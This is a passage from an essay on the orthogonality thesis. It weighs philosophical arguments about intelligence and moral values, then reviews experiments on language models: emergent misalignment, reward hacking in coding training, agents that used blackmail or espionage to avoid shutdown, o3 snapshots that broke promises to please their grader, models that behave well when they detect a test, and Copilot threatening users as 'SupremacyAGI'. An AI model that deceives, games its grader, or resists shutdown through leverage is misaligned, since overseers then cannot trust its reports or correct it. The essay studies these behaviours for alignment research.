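The third reply matters most. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

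As for the Go program, Häggström points out that intelligence also keeps an agent from believing false things. A cleverer machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it should conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", the conclusion may well be false. If "bad" means "productive of more suffering than pleasure", the machine could easily see that the conclusion is true without caring about it.

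Häggström also criticises his own argument. His answer to Lindenfors assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend. The assumption would be false if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them has to obey them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and it amounts to the first four steps of the argument from moral knowledge. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, so he thinks it reduces the risk from AI without removing it.

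Müller and Cannon accept the possibility version if intelligence means skill at planning, as it does for Bostrom. They reject it only if intelligence also includes the ability to judge one's own goals. They warn that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, so their argument gives little support to anyone who expects such machines to be kind.

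### Adelstein's odds

Matthew Adelstein, who writes a philosophy blog, attacks the thesis more directly in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. He quotes Bostrom's statement of it and replies that an AI millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. He argues that a machine that conquered the world would hardly be ignorant of morality, since it would hardly be ignorant of calculus.

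The comparison with calculus is doubtful. A machine could learn that its calculus was wrong when its bridges fell down, but its bridges could stand even if its ethics were wrong. A commenter who shares Adelstein's realism argued that false moral views don't seem to lead to contradictions, so careful reasoning might make an agent's moral beliefs more consistent without bringing them nearer the truth. Adelstein replied that reasoning can also reveal new truths, and that someone might come to see on reflection that Parfit's man is irrational. Without an agreed way to check a moral belief, it is hard to see what would settle their disagreement about what reasoning can do.

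Adelstein is more willing than most writers to give numbers. He thinks moral realism is 85% likely to be true. He then adds a wager: if there are no moral truths, nothing matters, so people lose nothing by assuming that there are some. He gives the wager a 50% chance of being sound, which brings the total to

85% + (15% × 50%) = 92.5%.

The wager might be a good reason for people to act as if realism were true. It can't make a machine any kinder, because if there are no moral truths, a superintelligence won't discover them, however sensible it is to bet on their existence. So only the 85% is relevant. Adelstein also says that his confidence in the orthogonality thesis is close to 50%. If the argument from moral truth is his only reason for doubting the thesis, he must think that the steps after realism have a combined chance of about

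50% / 85% ≈ 59%.

He answers Bostrom's point about overriding desires by saying that developers train AI systems and don't write desires into them directly. If they learned to do so, he adds, they could write in good ones. This is a sensible reply to a forecast of disaster, but it doesn't affect the possibility or constructibility versions, since people who could write in good desires could also write in bad ones.

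He mainly opposes a forecast. He says the question is whether an agent people actually designed would recognise that some things aren't worth doing, not whether we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. When a commenter suggested that the issue was probability rather than possibility, he agreed, and said it was plausible that such agents would be moral by default just because they were clever. So he starts by quoting the possibility version but ends up attacking the independence version and the default-misalignment claim. He still thinks there is about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

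### Does education make people better?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is clearer about which version he is attacking. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a 2023 post written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he grants that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips. He rejects the thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He thinks intelligence and goals usually diverge that much only when someone has made an effort to separate them.

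He doesn't say how large the angle is, but statistics offers one way to interpret it. If you measure two quantities from their averages, the correlation between them is the cosine of an angle. A right angle gives a correlation of zero, and an angle of 75° gives

cos 75° ≈ 0.26.

With a correlation of that size, differences in intelligence would explain only about 7% of the variation in how good agents' goals were. The independence version would be false, but a system's intelligence would still be a poor predictor of whether it was safe.

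Aaronson rejects the practical version mainly because he believes in education. If it were true, he argues, learning would help people to get what they want without improving what they want. He thinks learning has done both, and credits it with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. Adelstein quotes this argument in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. A commenter there had never realised that academics believed college makes students more ethical, and suggested testing that belief.

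He describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had Einstein's generation of refugee physicists, the codebreakers and, in his opinion, all the philosophers who wrote clearly, while the professors who supported Hitler were mostly mediocre. He concludes that the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a short summary of his article, Dung uses the same scientists to explain why people find it natural to connect intelligence with moral insight, but argues that the connection doesn't refute the thesis.

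The history is more complicated than this. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, two of the most prominent Nazi physicists, had both won the Nobel Prize. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference, which organised the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. The winning side in the war also included Stalin. Many of the best scientists left Germany because the regime had dismissed Jews from its universities, so their departure is better evidence about the regime than about the effect of intelligence on morals.

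Aaronson could accept all these exceptions, since he claims only a tendency. Decent countries may attract better scientists, but a cruel superintelligence wouldn't need to attract anyone, because it could copy itself.

### From people to machines

Even if education does improve people's goals, it may do so for reasons that don't apply to machines. Students arrive with things they care about. Someone who dislikes suffering may stop eating pork after learning how pigs live. A paperclip maximiser that learned the same facts would have no reason to change its behaviour, because it doesn't care about suffering. Students also spend years among teachers and friends who reward them for being decent, and they leave with careers and reputations that they could lose by committing a crime. If these are the reasons educated people behave better, a machine could have all of their knowledge without behaving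 any better.

Humans are also a narrow sample of possible minds. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem very different to us, but their brains are almost identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. A pattern that holds among humans may not hold among other kinds of minds.

The inference is nevertheless common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a machine that performs better will also be more moral. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh makes the assumption openly in a column for Arab News, writing that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. He adds that he isn't using "intelligence" in the usual sense, so it is hard to know how much kindness his definition already includes.

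Rafizadeh also suggests that a superintelligence might find violence and domination inefficient. That would give it an instrumental reason to be peaceful, which would last only as long as peace was useful.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument, which Dung discusses. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have problems with other kinds of thinking as well as with morality. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. A highly intelligent machine might then acquire moral sensitivity in the ordinary course of its development, and that sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its mind.

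Dung accepts that Railton's view is consistent with the letter of the orthogonality thesis, because Railton allows that an immoral superintelligence is possible. But if removing a machine's moral sensitivity would always make it less intelligent, the strong version would be false. Even then, the loss might be too small to reassure anyone, since a machine could lose a tenth of its ability and still be far more capable than people.

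Dung replies that sensitivity to what is right is an ability, whereas the thesis is about goals. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that a machine needs particular goals before it can learn certain skills. Current methods give some reason to doubt that it does. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns it a reward, and developers can train it to excel at maximising almost any reward they choose. Systems that play video games often find loopholes and become extremely skilled at something pointless, such as going round in circles to collect points indefinitely.

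These are narrow skills, and Dung says it is an open question whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from just any reward. If only certain rewards could produce them, the choice of goals might be limited. That would help an optimist only if those rewards also produced kindness.

In his 2025 post *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson finds it encouraging that language models pick up a broad sense of good and evil from human writing, but says that calling this evidence for moral realism would be an overstatement. A system that learns what people call good in its training texts has learned about those texts. If all the writers had approved of slavery, it would presumably have learned to call slavery good.

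### Goertzel and the nasty machine

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would probably welcome the claim that intelligence leads to compassion. He wants AI to be developed faster, provided it is done in the right way, and prefers a decentralised form of accelerationism to e/acc. When Shapira asked him about the orthogonality thesis in a 2026 interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel called it "a very dishonest and misleading idea".

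He said it might be true in principle that you could attach any stupid goal to any level of intelligence, but he questioned the relevance of this. He argued that a mind's goals develop together with everything else in it, rather than being attached from outside, so some pairings of goals and intelligence may almost never occur.

Shapira then separated three claims: that some possible AI is extremely intelligent and has distasteful values, that such AIs are common among possible AIs, and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true and was less sure of the second. He said the only question that matters is what people will build. So he accepts the possibility version and rejects the independence version, and he accuses people of dishonesty when they use one to support the other.

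Goertzel also said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out nasty, but he has tried to convince himself of this and hasn't quite managed it. He told Shapira that he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a well-designed AI which is already compassionate will probably remain so as it modifies itself. He has shown this only for systems well above human intelligence, and he has no comparable argument that a nasty AI would become kind.

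In a picture Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström, an AI's goal is a ball that rolls across a landscape as the AI develops. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the ball could stop almost anywhere. If every superintelligence ends up obeying one true morality, there is only one resting place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, some good for people and some bad, and then it would matter a great deal where the ball started.

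Goertzel's advice fits this last picture. He wants developers to start their AI in a region from which it will roll towards compassion, and can't see why anyone would start it near the edge to find out what happens. He would make compassion one of its main goals and then bring it up to do useful work with people. He compares this to raising children, and says that bringing up his own five to be warm and loving isn't that hard. When Shapira objected that children have a built-in capacity for compassion, Goertzel agreed, and said that developers would need to give AI the right design too.

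This makes him optimistic about alignment, which is different from expecting benevolence by default. He thinks the mainstream AI industry isn't making the effort he recommends. He also worries about who might control the first human-level systems, and about systems whose goal is to make one country dominate the rest. If intelligence reliably led to compassion, neither would be a lasting problem.

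### What might moral truth require?

Suppose, though, that every superintelligence will discover the moral truths and obey them. People should be pleased only if obeying those truths would be good for people, and nobody knows whether it would be.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Häggström explains that a superintelligence that obeyed this morality would convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so it would convert us as well.

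Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people would let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium but keep the Milky Way for themselves. With a hundred billion other galaxies full of pleasure, this would give up only about one hundred-billionth of the total. But a machine that always did what produced the most pleasure would convert the Milky Way too, because a galaxy of hedonium would contain far more pleasure than all the people who could live there. People could have the compromise only if they could choose the machine's values, which would be impossible if every superintelligence had to obey the true morality.

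Other moral theories would be safer for us. If people have rights that nobody may violate for the greater good, a moral superintelligence would leave us alone. But it might also decide animals have rights. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and a machine that regarded this as an enormous crime might take drastic steps to stop it.

Some writers accept the possibility calmly. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might find them convincing. They don't advocate the view themselves, and they say that extinction needn't involve harming anyone. Adelstein writes that if it would be objectively good to kill us, then we should be killed. That position is consistent for someone who hopes only that the right thing will happen, but an accelerationist who expects AI to cure diseases and make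 everyone rich is hoping for something else.

Moral insight can also be hard to tell from error. If a superintelligence announced that some practice people value is a terrible wrong, it might have discovered a truth we had missed, as abolitionists once did, or its reasoning might be badly mistaken. In either case, it would disagree with us and offer arguments too difficult for us to follow. *Against Coercion* predicts that an AI that sees itself as a moral agent will reject values that treat it as a mere tool. If so, people who suspected a mistake might be unable to correct it.

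## What do experiments on AI models show about intelligence and values?

Most of the arguments so far have relied on examples of people, animals and imaginary machines. Researchers can also run experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can retrain a model and see whether its values change while its abilities stay much the same, or compare the values of more and less capable models.

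These experiments record what a model does or says it prefers. They don't observe its final goals directly, so "values" here means whatever pattern best explains the recorded behaviour and stated preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "motivation" in a similarly modest sense that includes even a tendency to put a closing bracket after an opening one.

### The same abilities with different values

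Developers usually make a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the answers the developers want, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write code with security flaws. To their surprise, the model began to behave badly in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Some of the same team later trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then answered questions on other subjects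 as if it were from the 19th century, asserting that a woman's proper place is in the home.

Neither change required making the model less intelligent. Hiding a flaw in a program takes at least as much understanding of code as avoiding one. The experiments therefore support the constructibility version for machines at today's level, since the same builders produced both a pleasant assistant and a nasty one from the same starting point.

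But the builders trained only one bad habit and got many others they didn't choose. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned its narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also found that the misalignment is uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions will bring it out.

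One plausible explanation is that a model trained on millions of stories already has a concept of a villain, so "act like a villain" may be easier to learn than "write insecure code but otherwise be kind". This would fit Jessica Taylor's suspicion that a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it. It would also explain why the effect depends on context. When a user wanted insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could help without becoming worse in general, presumably because helping a student isn't villainous.

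Bad behavior learned in training doesn't always spread so far. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, that learned to cheat in a large set of coding exercises. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but Kimi didn't. Both also cheated in a chess test they hadn't trained on, but they sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers.

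Training in good behaviour can also improve behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an otherwise ordinary training programme at OpenAI. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of computing power. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on other subjects, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health. When the researchers later fine-tuned the model trained in beneficial traits to give bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine declined far less than that of a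 model without any reinforcement learning, though they couldn't say how much of this came from the beneficial traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

A team led by Chloe Li showed that two models can learn the same preferences and generalise from them differently. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes the experiment. Li's team took two identical models and trained each on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model's documents explained the preferences as pro-American, and the other's explained them by affordability. The team then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese preferences. The first model went on to take pro-American positions on public policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

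In the team's main safety test, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can use blackmail or espionage to prevent this. Training on documents that explained the intended values reduced the average rate of misconduct from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The team hasn't tested whether the improvement would persist after heavy reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to make AI kind, but the researchers were trying to make it kind, so the results don't show that it would become kind without that effort. They also don't show that people can build a machine with almost any goal. A helpful assistant, a cheat and an admirer of Hitler are a small sample of possible characters, and all of them are recognisably human.

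### Do more capable models have better values?

Retraining a model shows what people could build, but the independence version is about the systems they actually build, so researchers have to test it by comparing models that differ in ability.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, swapping the order in case the model simply favoured the first option. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of a model choosing *x* over *y* was

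*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the fraction inside the brackets equals 1, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Preferences became more coherent as models improved on a standard test of knowledge. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of cases. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they gave the answer they were estimated to value most more than 60% of the time. However, a model can have coherent preferences without being kind.

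Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had preferences more like one another's. This counts against the independence version, since a model's capability helped predict its preferences. But the researchers suspect that the preferences converged because the models had trained on much of the same text. If so, the convergence is only weak evidence that all intelligent systems would share those preferences.

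The models' preferences were mixed. More capable models tended to be more opposed to AI gaining power by force, with some exceptions. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which is desirable only if those values are good. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

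Another way to look for a link is to compare models' scores on safety tests with their scores on ability tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. Scores for truthfulness and alignment rose with capability, while scores for bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were less closely related to it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on the risk of helping someone make weapons.

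The paper treats the rising scores as a reason to distrust the tests, though an optimist might take them as evidence that intelligence improves values. Its concern is that a developer could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. For example, a test of truthfulness may mostly measure knowledge, so a model could score higher by knowing more without being more honest.

More recent tests measure how models behave. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored OpenAI's models on beneficial traits in realistic conversations and found substantial improvement from o3, released in April 2025, to GPT-5.5 Thinking, released a year later. The security company Gray Swan averages how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%,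 xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Some of the most capable models are therefore among the least likely to cheat. The developer also seems to matter a great deal. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI made all four of the models that cheated least, and Anthropic made the next two. Companies with the best engineers may simply be better at removing bad behaviour. Newer models also benefit from developers' experience with older ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has a rate of 8.0% on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

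Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, isn't negligible. At that rate, an agent that had a thousand similar chances to cheat in a week would cheat about eight times.

### Training a model to please its grader

Studying a single model as it trains avoids the problem of comparing models from different companies. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 to find out whether it was learning to do what people wanted or to please the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The snapshots came from one run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

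Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers gave the model false beliefs. They wrote thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If each copy adopts the style its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

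They made 36 such copies of each snapshot, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. To measure the effect, they compared how often the two copies used a feature:

gap = ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ is the rate when the grader favours the feature and the other authority opposes it, and *R*₂ is the rate when they swap sides. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two authorities, and changed comparatively little when it wasn't. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

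The researchers then tested behavior more serious than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and others described the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
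|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early snapshot's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the late snapshot's were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

The late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. Its beliefs about the grader had more influence on its behaviour. This is evidence against the independence version if the later snapshots were also more capable. But this link between capability and values wouldn't make models kinder, because a model like this will behave well only where it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

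The method seems to measure something real. When Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, it usually identified whom the model had been trained to please, though it often failed with the model trained to please users. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one feature of coding style, training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

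The trend may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this sort of training, and did not find the effect.

### Why traits spread during training

Developers rarely reward a model for caring about its grader, so researchers have tried to explain how such a trait could spread. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace informal arguments about misaligned traits with testable quantities.

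A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation, which Dan Hendrycks used to describe competition between AI systems, to the answers a single model gives in training. Suppose a model gives 50 confident answers, 30 of them correct, and 50 hesitant ones, 20 of them correct. If training copies only the correct answers, the share of confident ones rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded confidence. In the paper's toy experiment, traits likewise became more common if they went with high reward and rarer if they went with low reward. A trait that no answer displayed at the start could not spread.

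Pleasing the grader could spread like this because working out what the grader will check can earn reward in every task, whereas a trick for sorting lists earns reward only on sorting tasks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training therefore makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

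The motives a model has before reinforcement learning also matter. In Redwood Research's account, whether an AI system acquires a motive depends on how strongly training selects for it and how likely it was beforehand. Suppose 90% of a model's answers come from concern for users and 10% from a wish to please the grader. If both motives earn the same reward, training doesn't favor either. If pleasing the grader earns 1% more, and each round of training multiplies a motive's share in proportion to its reward, the two will be equally common after about 221 rounds. Geodesic, a research group, has used toy models to study how much a model's values before heavy reinforcement learning affect the values it ends up with. Optimists base their hope mainly on those earlier values.

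### Values from human text

The optimists argue that language models learn human values because they learn from human writing. To predict what people will write, a model has to learn what they admire, resent and feel guilty about. By the time developers begin to shape its character, it already has a detailed idea of what people consider good, so they don't have to steer it towards kindness from an arbitrary goal.

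This argument is better than most arguments for benevolence by default because it gives a source for the good values. It also answers part of the case for pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many motives could make an AI paint a barn red. But a model trained on human writing is much more likely to learn motives that appear in that writing than motives chosen at random from all possible goals.

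Several of the experiments fit this account. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained beneficial traits in conversations about health, and the traits spread to other subjects, as you would expect if the model already had a general idea of good behaviour. Even emergent misalignment can be encouraging. Astral Codex Ten explains that many people had expected training to produce "tiny islands of alignment" in an otherwise misaligned model. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general. Yudkowsky was among those who thought this might be very good news.

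The argument is that the good values come from the training text rather than from intelligence, so it contradicts only the default-misalignment claim. If more capable models absorb more of what is good in the text, the argument also contradicts the independence version.

But human writing also contains villains, and a model learns to imitate them as well as the heroes. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that after pre-training a model has no default personality and continues whatever text it receives in a suitable voice. Developers then train it to play one character, usually a friendly assistant, but it can still take on others. In February 2024, some users told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and resented having to worship it. Copilot often played along, calling itself their master and threatening them with torture and death. Microsoft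 fixed the problem within days.

A small experiment suggests what can happen when developers don't choose a model's character. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, decide its own rewards while it answered questions about itself and about moral dilemmas. He ran this 60 times with the same questions in the same order. The model became a lover of the universe in one run and a loyal servant of the Party in another, and in others it claimed human feelings or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a much larger model might behave differently. But all 60 runs started from a model trained on the same human text, and they didn't all end up with the same values.

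Reinforcement learning may also weaken the values a model learns from human writing. o3 had learned from an enormous amount of that writing, which generally disapproves of breaking promises, but it still came to depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. If developers keep increasing this kind of training, the optimist needs the values learned from text to survive it.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

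Højmark and colleagues also give a clear example of moral knowledge without moral motivation. In one run of the promise test, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, but the difference between 87% and 9% comes from about 300 runs in each condition. Both copies presumably had the same knowledge of what a promise was. Training them on different documents about who rewarded what was enough to change their conduct.

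An internalist could reply that the model never sincerely judged deception to be wrong. If so, a test of moral judgement can't show whether a model has the kind of judgement that would make it behave well.

Tests of conduct have a related weakness, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Some of the improvement in recent models could come from better guesses about what evaluators want. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained to give bad medical advice continued to behave well on other subjects. Better guessing would be a less natural explanation for that result, because the training rewarded bad behaviour.

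### A default that nobody observes

All the evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and companies train the ones they sell to behave well. Tests of commercial models can at best estimate

*P*(behaves well in tests | current ability, a great deal of effort),

whereas the hope of benevolence by default is about superintelligence and no special effort.

Removing the effort isn't simple, because a model fresh from pre-training has had no training in good conduct but also has no settled character. The o3 snapshots are closer to what the hope describes, since they came from a run without safety training. In the promise test, the late snapshot broke its word close to 87% of the time, even before the researchers gave it any new beliefs. That is a bad sign, but the test forces a choice between honesty and success, and the model was unfinished and had been trained mainly to succeed.

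A developer who did no safety work might still benefit from someone else's. Companies often fine-tune new models on answers from older ones, and Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that this can pass on unwanted habits. A version of Google's Gemini tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test, which they traced largely to the "teacher" model that had supplied the answers. Using a different teacher's answers for a small set of questions removed the habit, but leaving those questions out did not. Good habits could presumably be passed on too, so a new model's "default" may depend on how much care other developers took years earlier.

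The other gap is between today's models and superintelligent ones. If cheating keeps falling as models improve, their values could be improving, or developers could be getting better at catching and correcting cheating. Developers might stop getting better at this once a system's work became too difficult for anyone to check. A model whose main goal was to satisfy its grader might show no sign of trouble until then.

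More tests of the same kind wouldn't remove this doubt. If a model cheated in none of 1,000 independent tests, you could be about 95% confident that it cheats less than 0.3% of the time in situations like those. The calculation doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests, such as one in which the model could prevent people from correcting it.
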